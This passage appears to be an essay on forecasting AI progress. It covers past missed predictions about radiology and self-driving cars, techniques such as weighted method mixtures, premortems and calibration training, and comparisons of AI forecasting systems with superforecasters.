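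The best-known case in AI is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and radiologists' jobs have not gone away. In a 2025 article for Works in Progress, Deena Mousa reported that American hospitals had a record number of training places for diagnostic radiologists that year, even though regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

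Mousa gives several reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists. Many models detect only one or a few conditions, and they often do worse in hospitals that did not supply their training images. Insurers and regulators are reluctant to let software work alone. Radiologists also spend only about a third of their time reading images, and when they read faster, doctors tend to order more scans. Hinton's argument was about what AI can do, so it could have covered only the models' limitations.

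Hinton's narrower claim about AI's ability to read scans has held up better. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. They still checked the scans themselves, and breast screening is one of the more uniform tasks in the profession. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

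Promises about self-driving cars failed by a similar margin. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in the front seat. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has gone much further, with about 14 million driverless rides in 2025, but it still operates only in some places.

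Many people underestimated how hard it is to prove that a self-driving car is safe. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated for RAND how many test miles the proof would take. If a car causes F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−Fn). To be 95% sure that the car is no more deadly than a human driver, that chance must fall to 5%, which requires n = 3/F. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025.

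The same arithmetic helps explain why forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated it in self-driving cars. If an AI agent solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, then at least one of 10,000 agents working independently will almost certainly solve it, and a proof checker will find the correct answer among the failures. A car that completes 999 of every 1,000 trips safely has a far higher success rate, but that rate would mean 14,000 dangerous failures over 14 million trips, and no checker can remove them before they happen. Radiology is closer to driving, because a doctor may not learn for months that the software missed a tumour on a scan.

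## Ways to guard against overconfidence and missed possibilities

Forecasters cannot list every route to a new ability or every obstacle to it, but they can use procedures that reveal some of what they have missed and limit the damage from the rest.

### Mixing methods, with a share for none of them

One safeguard is to average the answers from several methods and keep back some weight for the chance that they are all poor guides. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2030. A threshold model gives 50%, base rates from other technologies give 5%, and a survey of researchers gives 15%. If progress takes a path that none of these methods describes, the forecaster guesses 25%. With a weight of 0.4 on the threshold model and 0.2 on each of the others, the forecast is

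0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.2 × 25% = 29%.

Each weight is the forecaster's probability that this method is the right guide, so the weights add up to 1.

| Threshold model (50%) | Base rates (5%) | Survey (15%) | Unlisted path (25%) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 24% |
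| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 30% |

The weight on the threshold model matters most, because its estimate is furthest from the others. Dropping the unlisted path moves the forecast by only one percentage point, since its 25% is close to the other methods' combined estimate. The weight reserved for the unlisted path matters when the listed methods agree and are wrong. If all three gave 0%, the forecast would still be 5%. If the event then happened, the logarithmic penalty would be 3.0 instead of infinite.

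Keeping some probability in reserve also makes it easier to add new hypotheses. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suspects that in this field the true hypothesis is often missing from everyone's list. His example is that most observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to predict the rise of large language models. He suggests adding new hypotheses as they turn up. A forecaster with 20% in reserve can give half of it to the new hypothesis and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

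How much probability to reserve for "other" depends on how much the list leaves out. In *The “Other” Option*, a chapter from his forecasting course, Steinhardt describes predicting which player would have the highest scoring average in one week of NBA basketball. He named five stars and gave "other" 23%, but the winner was not on his list. He now thinks "other" deserved 60% to 70%. The league has 30 teams, so even counting only each team's best player, he had left out 25 people. If each star was three times as likely to win as each of those 25, the five stars together had a chance of 5/(5 + 25/3), or 37.5%, which leaves 62.5% for "other". Past results also supported a large reserve. In an earlier season, the weekly leader was not among the season's six top scorers in 8 of 18 weeks.

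The probability given to "other" should be much lower when predicting the most popular film of a weekend, because only one or two films have a real chance. The 20% in the example is a judgement, since nobody has 18 comparable seasons of AI progress to count.

Misha Yagudin, a top-ranked forecaster whom Steinhardt quotes, recommends asking whether you have forgotten a plausible option, even when the question seems to allow only yes or no. When he forecast whether Saudi Arabia would cancel the Hajj because of the coronavirus, asking this led his group to several plausible options that the question had not suggested.

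*Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, by Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, derives a rule for weighting numerical estimates. If the errors are independent and estimate i is typically off by σᵢ, the best weights are proportional to 1/σᵢ². An estimate that is usually off by two years then gets four times the weight of one that is usually off by four. Steinhardt finds this too aggressive because errors are seldom independent, and uses weights closer to 1/σᵢ, which would make the ratio in this example about two to one.

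When several sources share errors, forecasters should give each one less weight. Kokotajlo's three closely related estimates for the automated coder, for example, should together get little more weight than one alone. This adjustment often changes the forecast only slightly. In *Combining Forecasts*, another lesson from the course, Steinhardt lowered the weight of an overlapping reference class on a question about a new autobiography's ranking, and his forecast moved from 34% to 36%. Thinking of another relevant fact helped more. A colleague noticed that autobiographies often stay near the top for a while, gave a probability well over 50%, and was right.

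Combining ranges takes more care than combining single numbers. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that an event will fall between 2027 and 2029, and another gives a 70% chance that it will fall between 2035 and 2045. Averaging the endpoints gives 2031 to 2037, which is narrower than the second forecaster's range and leaves out every year in the first's. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan recommend mixing the two distributions instead. The variance of the mixture is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of their centres. The centres are 2028 and 2040, and the typical errors are about one and five years, so the variance is (1 + 25)/2 + 36 = 49. Its square root is 7, so the combined range extends 7 years either side of 2034, from 2027 to 2041. Most of the variance, 36 of the 49, comes from the disagreement between the forecasters.

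Forecasters can also weight models by their past accuracy. *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* describes a method that does this for political forecasting models, using their performance in a trial period. The combined forecast was more accurate on new data than its component models. Johnson and West (2018) also let the weights vary with the outcome being forecast and allow for the possibility that the set of models is incomplete, but the forecaster still has to choose how much probability to reserve for that possibility.

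### Ways to widen the list

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise in which a team assumes that its project has just failed and writes down plausible reasons. Members can then raise private doubts without seeming disloyal. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes a version in which one group explains an imagined disaster and another explains an imagined great success, with everyone writing alone before anyone reads aloud. For an AI forecast, one group could assume that the predicted date has passed without the event, and the other that the event happened two years early.

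The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, Klein's article cites a single study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. They found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened, which psychologists call prospective hindsight, gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein presented this as a 30% gain in correctly identifying reasons, but the study did not check whether the reasons were correct. In a 2010 experiment with 178 students, Beth Veinott and colleagues found that a premortem lowered confidence in a plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, which is useful only to people who were too confident to begin with.

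Most other tests also concern plans that a team carries out itself. The thesis *Improving Planning* tested premortems with 52 Army cadets on field exercises. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site. It judged them very good at revealing risks, but it was writing to recommend the practice.

Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that premortems reduced overconfidence, but that people blamed their imagined failures on luck or the weather more than on their own skill and effort. A forecaster might likewise list wars and chip shortages but overlook a trend line drawn on the wrong scale. One remedy is to require that each premortem include at least one possible cause of failure in the forecaster's own method.

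Considering the opposite is quicker, and one person can do it alone. The forecaster gives an answer, writes reasons why it could be wrong, and answers again. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who wrote reasons against their answers to general-knowledge questions became better calibrated, whereas writing reasons in favour made no difference. In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to date historical events, then to assume they had been wrong and give a second date. Averaging the two dates cut the error by about 4%, compared with almost nothing when people just answered twice. Calseyde and Efendić (2022) report in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* that it also helps to answer as somebody who disagrees would.

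Listing two or three serious objections to a forecast is safer than listing ten, because long lists can backfire. Psychologists who study hindsight have found that people who must think of many alternative outcomes find it hard, take the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives exist, and become more certain.

In his 2022 series on neural networks, Steinhardt recommended forecasting AI by reasoning from several analogies, which he called anchors. A forecaster who anchors on current systems expects future ones to be similar but better. One who anchors on humans looks for things that humans do well and machines do badly. Steinhardt's examples were using tools such as search engines, learning efficiently and planning over months. He also used thought experiments as an anchor, especially asking what a perfect optimiser would do if it pursued exactly what training rewards. For instance, a system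 rewarded for producing likely text is not rewarded for truthfulness itself, so it should repeat common falsehoods, as language models did.

Steinhardt's *Anchor Weights for ML* gives rough weights to different reference points for predicting future ML systems: 4 for current systems, 3 for complex systems such as economies and ecosystems, 2 for thought experiments and 0.3 for humans, out of a total of 10.7. He argues that nobody can defend giving current systems five times the weight of thought experiments, or the reverse. One reader objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, because future systems may resemble people in some ways and not in others.

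Events since then support the objection. AI agents now routinely use search engines and other software, and they finish tasks that take people a day. The human anchor pointed towards both developments, although it had less than 3% of the weight. METR's time horizons are also a human anchor.

Scenario writing can expose gaps in a forecaster's thinking, as it did for *AI 2027*, but a vivid story also seems more likely than it is. In a test that the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005, political experts who broke the possible futures of Canada and Japan into increasingly detailed branches gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%, and their accuracy suffered. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected. Forecasters who use scenarios to find more possibilities should therefore rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%.

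None of these experiments tested forecasts of technology. The closest thing to a test on AI is Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast, in which he listed the possible improvements to Minerva one by one. He did well on two benchmarks, but he had no comparison group.

### Training and pooling

The effects of training are better measured. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The project randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to work with or without training, and alone or in teams. The training, which took less than an hour, taught people to look for comparable cases, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Over the four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. In the first year, teams were about 23% more accurate than individuals.

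Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) also credit better statistical pooling and finer scales for expressing uncertainty. A forecaster who can say only "unlikely" has to describe a 3% chance and a 20% chance the same way.

Calibration training in the narrow sense means answering many questions with a range, checking how often the ranges contain the true answer, and adjusting. If someone's 90% ranges contain the answer only 60% of the time and the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges need to be about twice as wide. The correct answers must be available soon, so people practise on general knowledge or short-term events.

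The project's gains all came from questions that were mostly about politics and economics and mostly resolved within a year. Sempere worries that practice on such questions teaches habits that hurt longer-range forecasts, such as expecting change to be slower than it seems. The superforecasters' errors on AI in the 2022 tournament fit that worry.

Pooling helped in that tournament too, but one of the project's most successful pooling techniques is risky for AI. Its statisticians averaged the forecasts and then pushed the result away from 50%, because people who reach the same view from different evidence should together be more confident than any one of them. A simple version squares the odds, so an average of 70%, or odds of 0.7 to 0.3, becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or 84%.

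Sharpening a pooled forecast goes wrong when the forecasters have all read the same evidence. Suppose a crowd gave 7% to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, as Todd did. Squaring the odds would cut that to 0.6% and raise the logarithmic penalty when it happened from 2.7 to 5.2. People who forecast AI follow many of the same benchmarks and newsletters, so anyone pooling their forecasts should sharpen the result little or not at all.

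Discussion can also lead forecasters away from good estimates. In the 2022 tournament, experts lowered their fairly good estimates of training costs after hearing from superforecasters. In the Delphi method, which Steinhardt and Jagadeesan describe, forecasters write down their predictions and reasons separately, read each other's, revise over one or more rounds, and then average their predictions. In some versions they share their reasons but not their numbers, which might have helped in the tournament.

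### Keeping score without overcorrecting

Forecasters can learn from a miss only if they know what caused it, so a useful record of a forecast includes the probability, the resolution rule, the starting figure and its date, the method, and a date for checking the answer. On that date, the forecaster scores the prediction against a baseline and looks for the step that failed. For example, if a revenue forecast was too low because its starting figure was four months old, the fix is fresher data. Raising the growth rate as well would correct for the same error twice.

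Sempere quotes the programmer Dan Luu's review of futurists' long-range predictions. Luu found that the relatively accurate futurists knew their subjects deeply and tended to have learned from past errors. The poor predictors seldom examined their errors seriously and often used a few lucky hits to sell their next predictions.

People may speak less freely in a premortem if a written record is kept. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommend premortems for American national security strategy, warn that the results might leak to the press or Congress, or that participants might use the exercise to weaken a plan. They have therefore run premortems in a trusted group without a written record. This makes candour easier, but nobody can later check which worries were justified.

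The mixture from the start of this section shows how a result can correct the method as well as the forecast. Suppose the threshold model had given an earlier milestone a 60% chance, base rates 10%, the survey 20% and the unlisted path 30%, and the milestone was reached. Multiplying each method's weight by the probability it gave the milestone yields 0.24, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Dividing these by their total gives new weights of 0.67, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.17. With the new weights, the forecast for 2030 rises from 29% to 39%, even though each method's own forecast is unchanged.

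Several misses in the same direction call for more caution, because they may all come from a single mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts disagree about what the underestimates of AI progress mean. Some treat those from 2022 to 2026 as one large, correlated miss and expect a return to normal. Others think that starting from base rates, which works almost everywhere else, is the wrong method for AI.

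The size of the correction for past misses should depend on how correlated they are. If n errors have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors, so five misses with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Suppose actual gains were on average twice the forecast gains, and the forecaster gives the old method as much weight as two independent results. The correction should then cover 1.2/(1.2 + 2), or 37%, of the average miss on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the next forecast by 1.3. Treating the five misses as independent would multiply it by 1.64, and correcting for the full average miss would double it.

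It can even be unclear which way to correct a forecast. When forecasters discussed the surprising MATH score of 2022, one drew two lessons that can conflict. The first was that human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. The second was that detailed predictions about AI kept failing, so people should rely more on how long other technical challenges had taken. The second approach alone gave a median of about 35 years, which the forecaster would have shortened because AI was advancing quickly. A sensible update can also go too far, as with Epoch AI's forecast for FrontierMath in 2025, which was too high after one spectacular result.

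Accuracy on short-term questions is also a doubtful guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. Sempere calls it a "Faustian bargain" to weight people's long-range forecasts by their accuracy on questions that have already resolved. He imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. Someone who always says 0% has the better record until a pandemic comes, and the chance of ten years without one is 82%. Even after a pandemic, the Brier score hardly penalizes the mistake. Over 50 years with one pandemic, the forecaster who says 2% gets a total penalty of 0.98, and the one who says 0% gets 1. Only the logarithmic score clearly separates them, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens.

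### Signals and decisions agreed in advance

In November 2023, Sempere made the broader complaint that people seldom make AI forecasts to inform a decision. The first questions in the Metaculus tournament on AI progress asked how many language-processing papers would appear by 2030, what share of American GDP software would contribute, and how cheap graphics chips would become. Somebody deciding whether to start a company wants to know how often such companies succeed and what they earn. He suggests asking whether a particular line of safety research will work, or whether a funder will later judge its own grants a success, but concedes that these are worse forecasting questions because they are harder to settle. IARPA, by contrast, paid for forecasting research to improve intelligence reports that officials used.

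An early indicator connects a forecast to a decision. People choose a measurement that should come out differently depending on who is right, and agree beforehand on a threshold, a date, who will do the measuring, and what they will do in response. One candidate is whether METR's 80% time horizon reaches eight hours by the end of 2027. Either of METR's usual trends would reach that level by then, while the median LEAP expert expected it only by 2030.

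Suppose an official thinks the trend is equally likely to continue or slow sharply, and estimates a 90% chance that the horizon will reach eight hours in time if the trend continues and a 15% chance if it slows. If the horizon does reach eight hours in time, the probability of a continuing trend rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.15), or 86%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.85), or 11%. An indicator with the same chance of crossing its threshold in both cases would leave the probability at 50%.

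Agreeing on the threshold early removes the temptation to explain a result away, but once a score triggers costly rules, companies have a reason not to publish it, as some of the AI Digest's participants expected with Cybench. OpenAI rates the dangers of its own models, so outsiders depend on its judgement. An indicator works best when an independent group measures it and companies can't easily withhold the result.

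Officials must often act before any indicator makes the timing clear, but they can look for a choice that does tolerably well across the plausible dates. Suppose a government is preparing for AI that can do most office work. The invented losses below include both the cost of preparing and the damage from being unprepared.

| Choice | AI arrives in 2028 | In 2033 | In 2045 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
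| Prepare fully now | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Start small, expand if the indicator passes its threshold | 40 | 15 | 10 |

With probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, the expected losses are 24 for full preparation, 38 for waiting and 20.5 for the small start. The small start remains the best choice for any chance of 2028 between about 1% and 40%, as long as the other two dates keep their relative odds. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 35% should therefore both choose the small start, even though they disagree about dates. If one of them put it at 50%, the disagreement would matter, because full preparation would then be better.

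Such a table depends on guesses about costs and, like a forecast, can miss an option or an outcome. But it shows which disagreements would change a decision, which helps forecasters choose where to focus.

### Whether AI forecasters help

Language models can now make forecasts, usually inside a program that has them search the news, build an argument and produce a probability. Most tests of these forecasts have used ForecastBench, which combines dataset questions, generated automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, with market questions taken from prediction websites.

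In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of whether it was equally accurate overall had a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think the two differed, though this doesn't prove they are equal. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would do on newer ones by a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

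Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to that baseline. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The company pointed out that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the project's experiments had shown that teams do better. It also complained that some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, only require looking up statistics. Finally, it cited the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests copying.

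The criticism of the baseline is fair, but contests with live opponents support the same conclusion as ForecastBench. Good Judgment cited Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten AI systems "by a large margin". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) shows how quickly that margin shrank. A score of zero would mean the ten best AI systems, pooled, did as well as Metaculus's ten professionals.

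| Season | Score of the pooled AI systems |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Pooling all 274 systems gave −12.1, much worse than pooling the best ten, so a larger crowd is no better when most of its members are weak. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027, and the summer result is consistent with that.

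Progress might then stop. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because events are partly random and people are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports and film revenue by only 3% to 6%. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, still sees about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people, partly because sports leagues work hard to make results unpredictable.

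Superforecasters have been poor at forecasting AI progress, so matching them is a modest achievement. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. AI systems read the same news and market prices as people do, so they may make many of the same errors, which combining their forecasts with people's would not cancel out. Telling an AI forecaster to assume that progress is fast does not help either. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog's author, Scott Alexander, that the forecaster then raises every AI-related estimate without working out the consequences of fast progress.

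AI forecasters are also weak or untested on the forecasts decision-makers most need. An official choosing a policy wants conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of an accident would change if a law passed. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody has yet had time to score AI systems on forecasts several years ahead.

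The clearest advantage of AI forecasting systems is their low cost. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander paid $8 for an AI system's estimate of the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and gave 7%, while another company's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. At that price, a forecaster can ask the same question in ten wordings to see how much the answers vary, or ask which possibilities are missing from a list.

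Low-cost forecasts from AI systems could also provide the missing evidence about premortems and other safeguards. Companies already give their systems snapshots of past data and rerun old questions with different instructions. People who remember the outcome can't be tested this way. A researcher could give a system only what was public in August 2021 and test whether a premortem raises the probability it assigns to a 50% score on MATH. The system would have to run on a language model whose training data ended before Google published that result, because otherwise the data might include the answer.
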